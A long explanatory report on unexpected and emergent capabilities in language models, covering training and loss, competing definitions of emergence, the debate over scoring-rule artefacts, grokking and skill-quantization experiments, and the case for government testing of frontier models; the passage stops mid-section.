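# Unexpected capabilities in AI models, how well developers understand them, and the case for government measurement

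## What "emergent" and "not understood" mean for AI models

An unexpected capability is something an AI model can do that its developer did not predict. The term is mostly used for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and especially for large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on data and do not program their abilities one by one. They cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do, and afterwards they can explain only part of how it does it. This is a main reason people give for governments to test and measure AI models themselves. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) already suggested that governments track the progress of AI capabilities to give policymakers better evidence.

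Much of the disagreement comes from people using "emergent" and "not understood" to mean different things. Both terms are easier to understand if you know roughly how developers build a language model.

### How developers make a language model

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in that 2019 post, is tiny by present standards, but OpenAI described it in enough detail for it to serve as an example. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. It calculates these probabilities using its parameters, or weights, and the largest version of GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion. The parameters start out as random numbers, so the first predictions are useless. The training software then goes through a large body of text, which for GPT-2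 was 40 gigabytes from some 8 million web pages. It compares each prediction with the token that actually follows and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable.

The size of the error has a name, the training loss. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

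Here xᵢ is the actual token at position i, p is the probability the model gave it based on the tokens before it, and N is the number of tokens. With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum. A probability of one half adds 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues), the GPT-2 technical paper, reports the same measure for four sizes of model on Wikipedia articles, which the researchers had kept out of the training text. The smallest model was as uncertain about the next word as someone choosing evenly among 37.5 words, and the largest as someone choosing among 17.5. The loss per word fell as the models got larger, from 3.62 to 3.27, 3.09 and 2.86. Researchers summarise such trends in scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate loss or test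 scores to computing power, data or model size. The formulas work very well for loss. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) cites curves that hold across more than seven orders of magnitude.

This procedure includes no instructions for translation or arithmetic. A model acquires such abilities because they help it predict text. For example, some of the English web pages in GPT-2's training text quote a French sentence and then give its meaning, and a model that has learned a little French will predict the meaning better than one that has not. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform whatever tasks its text demonstrates in order to predict that text. The model also learns from the data that apples grow on trees and that the verb "bring" needs an object. No programmer enters these facts, as CSET, a policy research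 centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer on emergence.

Training on next-token prediction, or pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training. They may train it on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the training software rewards some outputs and penalises others, based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Many models now also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while working on a task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, says that recent gains have come increasingly from these later techniques and less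 from size alone.

Developers aim for some abilities. A company that rewards a model for correct code wants and expects it to learn to program. But nobody writes down the method the model uses to program, or has a list of what else it learned during training.

### Capabilities and benchmarks

A capability is what a model can do under some conditions, as distinct from what it tends to do, and the conditions can make a large difference. Radford and colleagues prompted GPT-2 to summarize news articles by adding "TL;DR:" after each one. This abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" often introduces a summary online. On a measure of overlap with reference summaries, the model averaged 21.4 with this hint and 15.0 without it. Both scores are poor (three random sentences from the article scored 21.0), but the model's parameters were identical in the two cases. Anyone who tested it only without the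 hint would have underestimated it. Researchers call the effort to draw out a model's best performance "elicitation".

To compare models, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In the Children's Book Test, the model chooses which of ten words fills a gap in a story, so blind guessing would score about 10%. On common nouns, the four sizes of GPT-2 scored 87.7%, 92.4%, 93.5% and 93.3%, from smallest to largest. The largest model did no better than the second largest, although its loss on the Wikipedia articles was lower. Loss measures prediction averaged over a lot of text, while a benchmark tests one kind of task, so forecasting the loss is not enough to forecast the score.

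### Three meanings of "emergent"

The oldest meaning comes from the study of complex systems. Engineers can use a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, to predict how water flows, without tracking the position and momentum of any single molecule. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) call a system emergent when the whole can be described in a new and much shorter way that still predicts its behaviour. Emergence in this sense need not be abrupt or surprising.

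Researchers disagree about whether language models' abilities are emergent. CSET considers every ability of a neural network emergent, because people design only the network's basic structure and its training algorithm. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, also argues that these abilities are emergent in the sense used in physics and biology, because they arise from many simple units working together and no single unit has them. Krakauer and colleagues would call an ability emergent only if researchers could also show new, compact representations inside the network. They contrast models with crystals, whose structure forms from simple parts without such tuning. Training adjusts each of a model's parameters individually to fit a vast amount of human text, so good performance alone may simply be learning.

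The question of measurement depends little on who is right. According to Krakauer and colleagues, emergence in this sense makes systems easier to predict, provided one has found the right level of description. That is why engineers can build bridges without quantum mechanics. So the fact that models are complex systems does not by itself show that they are unpredictable.

Wei and colleagues gave the word a narrower meaning in 2022. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. Scores stay near the level of random guessing until models reach some threshold size, then rise well above that level. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Berti and colleagues surveyed the competing definitions and found that this one was the most used in academic work.

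Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence is loose if read literally. CSET notes that the wording does not require an ability to appear suddenly, though Wei and colleagues plainly meant that it should. Professional basketball players have abilities that they lacked at the age of five, but nobody would call those emergent. The scale at which a model gains an ability is also not fixed, and Wei and colleagues expect that better training data could lower it. Emergent abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models, but some other forecasting method might still succeed.

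In policy writing, an "emergent" capability is usually one that the model's developers did not expect. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues describes emergent capabilities as ones that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict "even with full information about the training setup". Whether a capability is emergent in this sense depends on what people knew beforehand, not on the model's size or the shape of any performance curve, so the same capability can be emergent for one forecaster and not for another. The term "unexpected capability" fits this meaning better and leaves "emergent ability" free for the definition based on size.

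Suddenness and unpredictability can each occur without the other. For example, a pile of uranium and graphite changes suddenly at a critical size, below which a chain reaction dies out and above which it sustains itself. According to Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success*, the physicists Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson took measurements on the finished pile on December 1, 1942, the day before the first reactor ran in Chicago, and were certain that it would become self-sustaining once the control rods came out. A model's ability could behave in the same way. If a test gives credit only for a complete answer, someone who knows how quickly the model is improving on the parts may be able to predict when its score will rise above zero.

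GPT-2's ability to translate French into English is an example of the opposite kind. Radford and colleagues had deliberately removed non-English pages from the training text, and they were surprised that the model could translate French at all. It scored only 11.5 points on a standard translation measure, against 33.5 for the best system that had learned without paired translations. Yet they report that performance across tasks rose log-linearly with model size, meaning that each doubling added roughly the same amount, with no sudden leap. An ability can therefore improve smoothly and still surprise developers who had not thought to measure it.

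### Three meanings of "not understood"

When people say that developers do not understand their models, they may mean that developers cannot predict, before training, what a model will be able to do. They may also mean that nobody can explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. The field of interpretability aims to provide such explanations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledged in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

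People understand the individual parts of a neural network. An artificial neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Mathematicians have had models of this kind since 1943. But people can describe each neuron completely and still be unable to derive what the whole network will do, which Havlík calls "creation without understanding". Havlík also cites an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about one ten-billionth could alter the trained network as much as redrawing all the starting weights. The experiment does not show that the network's abilities differ much from one training run to the next.

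A finished model may also have capabilities that nobody knows about, however long it has been tested. Wei and colleagues thought this was likely true of the models of 2022, because users can give a model any task they can put into words. CSET observes that a test can show that a model has a capability but can almost never show that it lacks one. For example, if a tester fails to find a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, an automated search may still find one.

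These failings can occur separately. Scaling laws predict a model's loss quite accurately without anyone knowing how the network achieves it. Nobody had predicted GPT-2's ability in French, but Radford and colleagues later found about 10 megabytes of French that had slipped through their filter, along with English pages that contained translations. This partly explained where the ability came from, without any examination of the network's internals. Progress in either interpretability or forecasting would not automatically bring progress in the other.

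### The argument for government measurement

With these distinctions in place, the case for government measurement comes down to a short argument:

1. Frontier models acquire capabilities that their developers do not predict.
2. Developers cannot read those capabilities off a model's internals.
3. Developers know more about their models than governments do.
4. Therefore, governments should test and measure the models themselves.

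If developers can neither foresee a capability nor find it by inspection, somebody has to test for it. Developers largely don't understand their models, but they still know more about them than anyone else, including governments. That gap in knowledge is the reason not to leave all of the testing to firms. Bengio and colleagues list what firms know and often keep to themselves: the training data, the safety problems that came up in development, and the results of internal tests. Leading companies also have internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell.

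However, the conclusion depends on more than the three premises. It also assumes that governments need this knowledge for decisions they have to make, that tests can supply it, and that a cheaper remedy, such as legally requiring firms to disclose what they know, would not work as well. Neither a government laboratory nor a company can use tests to prove that a model lacks a capability.

The strongest evidence on the claim about prediction would be forecasts written down before a model existed and then compared with its results. A formula fitted afterwards is much weaker evidence. Test scores across model sizes and controlled training experiments can show whether abilities arrive abruptly, which makes forecasting harder, but abruptness and surprise are not the same thing, as GPT-2's French shows. Capabilities discovered only after a model's release would support the premise directly, although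 a collection of surprises leaves out the times developers guessed right.

The claim that models' internals are poorly understood would be much weaker if researchers could examine a model, predict an ability that nobody had tested for, and confirm it with a test. Explaining a behaviour that is already known would be weaker evidence against the claim. The evidence on what firms know and governments do not comes from what companies disclose, what access official testers get, and whether those testers find things the company had missed or withheld. Whether these claims support government measurement depends on how well the results of government testing so far hold up outside the test, and whether they have changed anyone's decisions.

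## Evidence from test scores across model sizes

The belief that AI models gain abilities suddenly rests mostly on graphs of benchmark scores against model size. In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which the scores stay near chance and then jump. Critics replied within a year that many of the jumps result from how researchers score the answers. The dispute affects the case for government measurement, because if a different scoring method would have shown steady progress, a developer might have predicted the ability.

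### The jumps collected in 2022

Wei and colleagues mostly gathered results that others had already published. The models ranged from 2.1 million to 540 billion parameters and came from six families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and a model from Anthropic. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new problem, and the model gets no further training.

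Arithmetic is the best-known case. In three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti and colleagues, takes these figures from a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues. If each doubling in size had continued to add as many points as it did between the two smaller models, the largest would have scored about 32%. The size at which the jump happens also differs between model families. On a set of addition, subtraction and multiplication problems, GPT-3's score rose clearly above zero at 13 billion parameters, but LaMDA's did so only at 68 billion.

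A second case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing gives 50%. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than that even at its full 175 billion parameters, and neither did Chinchilla. OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM without that change, and it scored above chance at 540 billion parameters, after a large jump from the 62-billion version. This is the closest the 2022 collection comes to a documented surprise, because the developers had written down an explanation for the failure and a larger model of much the same design succeeded anyway.

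The third case is MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on 57 subjects from history to law. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored around 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The largest versions of Gopher and Chinchilla, with 280 billion and 70 billion parameters, scored far higher.

Wei and colleagues set no numerical cutoff for "near random" or "well above random". Two of them sorted 210 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, by hand and acknowledged that the sorting was partly subjective. Their lists contain 67 emergent tasks, 58 on which scores rose smoothly, and 45 on which no model beat guessing. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, including some with too few questions to judge and five on which larger models did worse. Jumps were common in this sample, but most tasks did not show one. The researchers also could not find a type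 of task on which scores reliably jump. Arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share of emergent tasks, although the most famous example comes from that category.

### What BIG-bench added

For BIG-bench, 450 authors at 132 institutions put together 204 tasks that they believed were beyond the models of the time. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), by one of those authors, summarises the findings. Scores rose gradually and predictably on tasks that depend mainly on knowledge or memory. Breakthroughs came on tasks with several steps or components, and on tasks with a brittle scoring rule.

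The BIG-bench paper also calculates how sudden an improvement is, rather than judging it by eye. It divides the gap between the best and worst scores in a model family by the typical step in score from one size to the next (the square root of the median squared step). In an example from Berti and colleagues, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The gap is 85 points and the typical step is 10, so the result is 8.5.

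A numerical measure of sudden improvement can disagree with a visual reading of the graph. Berti and colleagues report that a task about the periodic table ranked high for sudden improvement, although Wei and colleagues listed it among the tasks that improve smoothly. The BIG-bench paper also reports that some abrupt leaps disappeared when answers could earn partial credit.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

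Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), turned that observation into a general explanation. They assume that the test loss, a model's average error on data kept out of its training, falls smoothly as models grow. Suppose that the loss per token follows a simple scaling law,

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The probability p that the model gets a single token right is then e^(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that an answer has L tokens and the scoring rule gives credit only if every one of them is right. If the tokens are independent of each other, the score is

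accuracy ≈ p^L

while the average number of wrong tokens is only L(1 − p). For an answer of ten tokens, the two measures compare as follows:

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Answers wholly right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% | 0.1 |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model's errors fall from five to two, and its accuracy rises by 11 points. When p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, its errors fall by less than one, but its accuracy rises by 55 points. Someone who looked only at accuracy would see a model that could hardly do the task and then suddenly could.

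Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens in real answers are not independent. A model that gets the first digits of a sum right is probably more likely to get the rest right, so the formula predicts the shape of the curve better than it predicts exact scores.

Multiple-choice questions need only one right choice, but the usual scoring rule still gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. On a question with two options, a model that raises the probability of the correct one from 49% to 51% goes from zero to full marks. The overall score jumps only if many questions cross this threshold at about the same model size.

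Small test sets can also hide improvement. A model that gets each token right half the time will produce a perfect ten-token answer about once in a thousand attempts, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. A weaker model, with a 40% chance per token, is about nine times less likely to get an answer right and will almost certainly score zero too. If both score zero, a graph of their scores will show no improvement from the weaker model to the stronger one.

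### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on four GPT-3 models that the public could query, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They had the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only perfect answers, the familiar jump appeared for answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to reach the right answer, the models improved steadily with size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got some answers exactly right. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

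Berti and colleagues find the arithmetic results less convincing. Some of the supposedly smooth curves are irregular. The graph for the larger test set has a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from 1% to 10% takes up as much space as a rise from 10% to 100%. On an ordinary axis, accuracy on the longer answers still jumps from below 10% to almost 100%. They also doubt that counting wrong tokens measures arithmetic ability. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000.

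These two readings of the arithmetic results are compatible, because small models could do a little of the task but only larger models could do it well enough to be useful.

Most of the other model families were closed to outsiders, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to the published BIG-bench scores. The benchmark has 39 main scoring rules, but the hand-sorted emergent abilities appeared under only four of them, and over 92% appeared under just two, exact match and the usual multiple-choice rule. This is suggestive, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many tasks use those two rules. Several of the 39 are specialised, such as measures of gender bias, so few jumps could have appeared under them.

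Changing only the scoring rule, while keeping the task and the model fixed, is more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA on multiple-choice tasks where its scores had jumped, using the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. The jumps disappeared. However, Berti and colleagues count only three such tasks, and one of them had no clear jump under the original scoring.

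In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose. Nobody had reported sudden abilities in image models, so they trained several kinds and invented harsher scoring rules for them. One kind of network compressed and reconstructed photographs, and its average error fell smoothly as its size increased. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar results with handwritten characters by giving credit only if a network classified every character in a group correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump by itself, but not how many of the jumps in language models came about that way.

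Schaeffer and colleagues concluded in the paper that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a university news article, saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The paper's experiments do not support that claim, because none of them involved predicting anything about a model that did not yet exist.

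### All-or-nothing tasks

For many real tasks, partial credit is little use. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post replying to critics, Wei gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and 37 is no help even if it is closer than some other wrong answer. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares such tasks to clearing a one-metre hurdle. An athlete's jump height increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply.

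The same post points out that this also applies to long chains of reasoning, where a model has to get many steps right in sequence and one mistake can make the later steps wrong. There, p^L describes the task itself, whatever scoring rule the researchers choose. The all-or-nothing score is the right one for judging whether a model can now complete the whole task, but the partial score is more useful for early warning.

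But to use a smooth curve for early warning, a developer has to know in advance which partial measure matters, how it will improve, and how good it must get before whole answers come out right. Wei and colleagues had already found in 2022 that loss on six BIG-bench tasks improved while the models' scores were still near chance, but this did not let them predict when the scores would rise. Wei wrote in the later post that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores, although researchers have since tried to make such predictions. Windows on Theory adds that people often don't know how to break a hard task into simpler parts until somebody has solved it.

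### Thresholds that survive smoother scores

Some jumps in scores remain even when partly correct answers earn credit. Wei and colleagues rescored three BIG-bench tasks that ask the model to write out an answer, using every measure the benchmark offered, including ones that give partial credit. All the measures rose sharply at the same model size.

The most systematic evidence comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), who plotted test scores against training loss instead of model size in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They suspected that size was the wrong variable because a small model trained on a lot of good data can beat a much larger one. LLaMA-13B, for example, outperforms GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters.

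Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on twelve benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same score, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems), every model stayed at chance level until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which its scores climbed. Another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and up to 500 billion tokens of training, remained close to chance on those four.

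Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy with continuous measures on the two exam benchmarks. The probability that the models gave to the right option also stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, as the scoring-rule explanation would predict, but Du and colleagues found that this improvement was misleading. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75, where lower is better, while a model that confidently picks an option at random averages 1.5. The second model can therefore halve its score just by becoming less confident. Before the threshold, the models scored no better than 0.75.

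Wei and colleagues had seen something similar in LaMDA on three multiple-choice tasks. As the models grew, the loss fell for both right and wrong options, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two losses separated only around the size at which accuracy rose. This may explain part of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found when they rescored LaMDA with the Brier score. Havlík concludes that one has to know both whether a measure is continuous and what score a model would get without any mastery of the task.

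Du and colleagues' result also shows why a scaling law for loss does not by itself give a forecast of abilities. They combine the threshold, η, with a standard law for how loss falls with the number of parameters N when the amount of data is fixed:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to the data (α is positive in this version). An ability appears once L(N) falls below η, which happens at

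N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

A developer can estimate L∞, N₀ and α from small models, but can't know the threshold η for a new ability until some model has crossed it.

This evidence also has limits. Scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so the curves bend rather than jump. Extrapolating from the flat part would still fail to predict the climb, but a developer who tests the model during training gets more warning than a jump would give. The loss value of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' text and tokens, since loss depends on both. Models with equal loss can also differ in ability. Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but performed very differently on downstream tasks.

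### Where the dispute stands

Recent work attributes some of the jumps to scoring rules. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, advises researchers to try a continuous score before they claim emergence. It also recommends separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing solved examples from them, and looking inside the model for signs of progress that precede the jump. Few of the cases from 2022 have gone through all of these checks.

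However, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that the probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, jumped abruptly during training. Their models were small, with at most 410 million parameters, and the tasks were simple, such as continuing a repeated pattern. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), another paper led by Schaeffer, cites the finding that many tasks still show emergence under continuous measures.

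Other studies suggest that scores can change with model size in ways that are neither sudden nor smooth. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) sorts 46 tasks by the shape of their curves. On 28 of them, the scores did not follow a regular upward trend: some fell with size, some went up and down, some were too noisy to read or had no trend, and some jumped. Any of these patterns, not only a sudden jump, can cause a developer to predict a score wrongly.

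Berti and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Sun and Wang of two collections of openly available models, one with 1,186 models and the other with 4,569. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition across the whole population. This is good evidence against a universal size at which models acquire an ability. It is weaker evidence against sudden jumps within a single family, because scores from families that jump at different sizes, as GPT-3 and LaMDA did in arithmetic, will average out to a smooth curve.

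### What the curves cannot show

The graphs from 2022 have very few points. PaLM came in three sizes. Gopher had no version between 7 and 280 billion parameters, so its large gain on MMLU could have come suddenly at one size or steadily across that fortyfold range. Wei accepts that the curves might look smooth with enough sizes in between, but replies that developers increase size in big steps in practice, and that the rise would still be impossible to predict from the flat part of the curve.

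Larger models often differed from smaller ones in more than size. According to the training details that Wei and colleagues list, all of the GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens, which makes that family a fairly clean comparison. But LaMDA's 29-billion-parameter model was trained on 132 billion tokens and the next size up on 292 billion, and the jump in arithmetic came between those two. The largest Chinchilla model was trained on almost seven times as much text as the next largest. Comparisons between families are even harder. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance while much larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons, but nobody had trained the models needed to separate the effects of the two.

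The horizontal axis also leaves out much of what now drives progress. These curves mostly describe models that have only been pre-trained, and they don't account for reinforcement learning or the computing power a model uses for each answer.

Finally, each point on the graphs usually stands for a single training run, because developers rarely train a large model twice. Readers therefore cannot separate the effect of size from chance differences in the starting weights or the order of the data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that the same series of model sizes can produce a sudden jump or a smooth rise depending on the random seed.

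## Evidence from controlled training experiments

Developers could settle much of this dispute by training the same large model many times and studying every run, but that would cost too much, so researchers use small models instead. A small network can finish training in a few hours on one chip, so they can repeat the run hundreds of times and save copies of the network along the way. They can also write the training data themselves, so they know exactly what there is to learn. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) compare such networks to the mice and fruit flies used in neuroscience, and warn that the results, like those from mice, do not transfer directly to large models.

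How well a developer can predict a model's abilities depends partly on whether an ability builds up inside the network before a test can detect it, and on how much is due to chance. Experiments on small models have produced fairly clear results on both questions.

### Delayed generalisation

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) describes training a transformer with about 400,000 parameters to do arithmetic. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. One task was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, as hours do on a clock. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1. The researchers represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no digits to work with. They trained it on half of the possible equations and tested it on the other half.

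The network got almost all of the training equations right within 1,000 steps, each of which is one adjustment of the parameters. On the half of the equations left out of training, it barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to get almost all of them right. Power and colleagues called this late success "grokking". A test at step 50,000 would have shown that the network had memorised its training equations but could not divide.

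The researchers had chosen settings that made the delay especially long. For this run they turned off weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking all the parameters slightly and that helped their networks generalise from less data. Long delays were also typical only when the training set was close to the smallest one from which the network could learn the rule. Near that limit, on a task with permutations, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to success by 40–50%. With plenty of data, scores on the training and test equations rose more or less together. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, where it does not normally occur, and eliminated it in arithmetic. Whether a long delay occurs therefore depends on how researchers set up the training.

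### Progress before the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network does between memorising its training examples and learning to solve new ones. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It memorised these quickly and learned to do the rest after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. The researchers then analysed the trained network and found that it adds numbers by representing them as rotations around a circle and combining the rotations.

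Imagine the numbers from 0 to 112 evenly spaced round a circle. To add two of them, you turn by the angle of one and then by the angle of the other, and a total above 112 wraps round by itself. The network does this at several speeds at once. It gives each possible answer c a score that is close to

score(c) = Σ Aₖ · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where a and b are the numbers to add, k is the speed (or frequency) of rotation, and Aₖ is the weight of that frequency. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. A single slow rotation would hardly distinguish between neighbouring numbers: at k = 1, the number next to the right answer gets 0.998. This network used five faster ones, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour scores about −2.

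To check this, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's output, and its performance fell to chance. When they instead removed all the other frequencies, the network did slightly better than it had with nothing removed.

Because the researchers knew the method, they could look for it throughout the training run. They defined two "progress measures", quantities that change steadily before the ability appears in tests. One is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept, which falls as the rotation method takes shape. The other is its loss on the training sums when those frequencies are removed, which rises as the network relies less on memory.

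Until about epoch 1,400, the network only memorised. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but both progress measures moved steadily. The network was building the rotation method and already using it on sums it had memorised. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and the test loss suddenly dropped. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar pattern in subtraction modulo 97, where the network's internal structure keeps changing while its training and test scores stay constant.

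With the right measure, an observer would have had about 8,000 epochs of warning. But Nanda and colleagues found their measures only by studying the finished network. Researchers still typically derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier copies of the network, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures could not predict when the jump would come, apply only to small networks on this one task, and took a lot of manual work. The experiment is good evidence that sudden abilities can have gradual causes, but it doesn't give developers a way to look for an ability that nobody has seen yet.

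### Discrete skills

Language models learn a huge number of things, and their overall loss falls smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a theory that reconciles this with sudden abilities. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. Some skills help with prediction more often than others, and a model learns the most useful ones first. Suppose also that the k-th most useful skill helps with a share of the text

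pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. A model that has learned the first n skills still makes avoidable errors wherever the text needs a rarer one. If each missing skill costs the same amount of loss where it is needed, the avoidable loss is proportional to the sum of pₖ over all the skills after n, so

L(n) − L∞ ∝ n^−α

Here L∞ is the loss that would remain once the model had every skill. This is an ordinary smooth scaling law, even though the model acquired each skill in a single jump.

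Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on data they built to fit it. Each input contained a code for one of 500 subtasks and a string of 100 ones and zeros. Each subtask was to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions in the string was odd or even. The researchers set α to 0.4, so the most common subtask came up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. Networks with more neurons or more data learned more of the subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then fell sharply, but the average over all 500 declined smoothly.

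This proves that a smooth loss curve can hide many sudden gains, but the evidence that it does so in language models is mixed. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of openly available language models, on about 10 million tokens of text. For some tokens the loss dropped at one model size. More often it improved at several sizes, which fits the theory only if most predictions draw on many skills at once. They also sorted 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions into clusters that seemed to need the same skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory predicted that cluster sizes would fall off with an exponent of −1.08, and they measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That result is consistent with the theory, but also with quite different ones. Michaud and colleagues themselves say it might be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process.

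If the theory is right, a developer could forecast a skill by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. But the developer would have to know which skill to look for, and researchers still dispute details that affect the timing. In one version of Michaud and colleagues' model, the time a skill takes to learn is inversely proportional to its frequency, so the rarest of the 500 subtasks should take about 6,000 times as long as the most common. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "domino" model in which a network learns skills one after another at a steady rate, so the 500th would take only 500 times as long as the first. The theory also treats skills as independent, which *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises because some skills depend on others.

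### Skills made of other skills

Okawa and colleagues studied that kind of dependence in models that generate images. They used pictures of circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small, which makes eight combinations. They trained a model on four of these and tested it on the other four. The hardest was a small blue triangle, which differed in at least two features from everything in the training set. The model could draw rough shapes and sizes by the 4th epoch, but until about the 10th it made nearly everything red, the most common colour in its data. It managed blue in the easier new combinations around the 20th epoch, and suddenly became able to draw small blue triangles around the 40th.

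Their explanation is that a combined task needs all of its parts. If a model has a probability p of picking up each part at any given step, and the task needs n parts, then the probability that it can do the task after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

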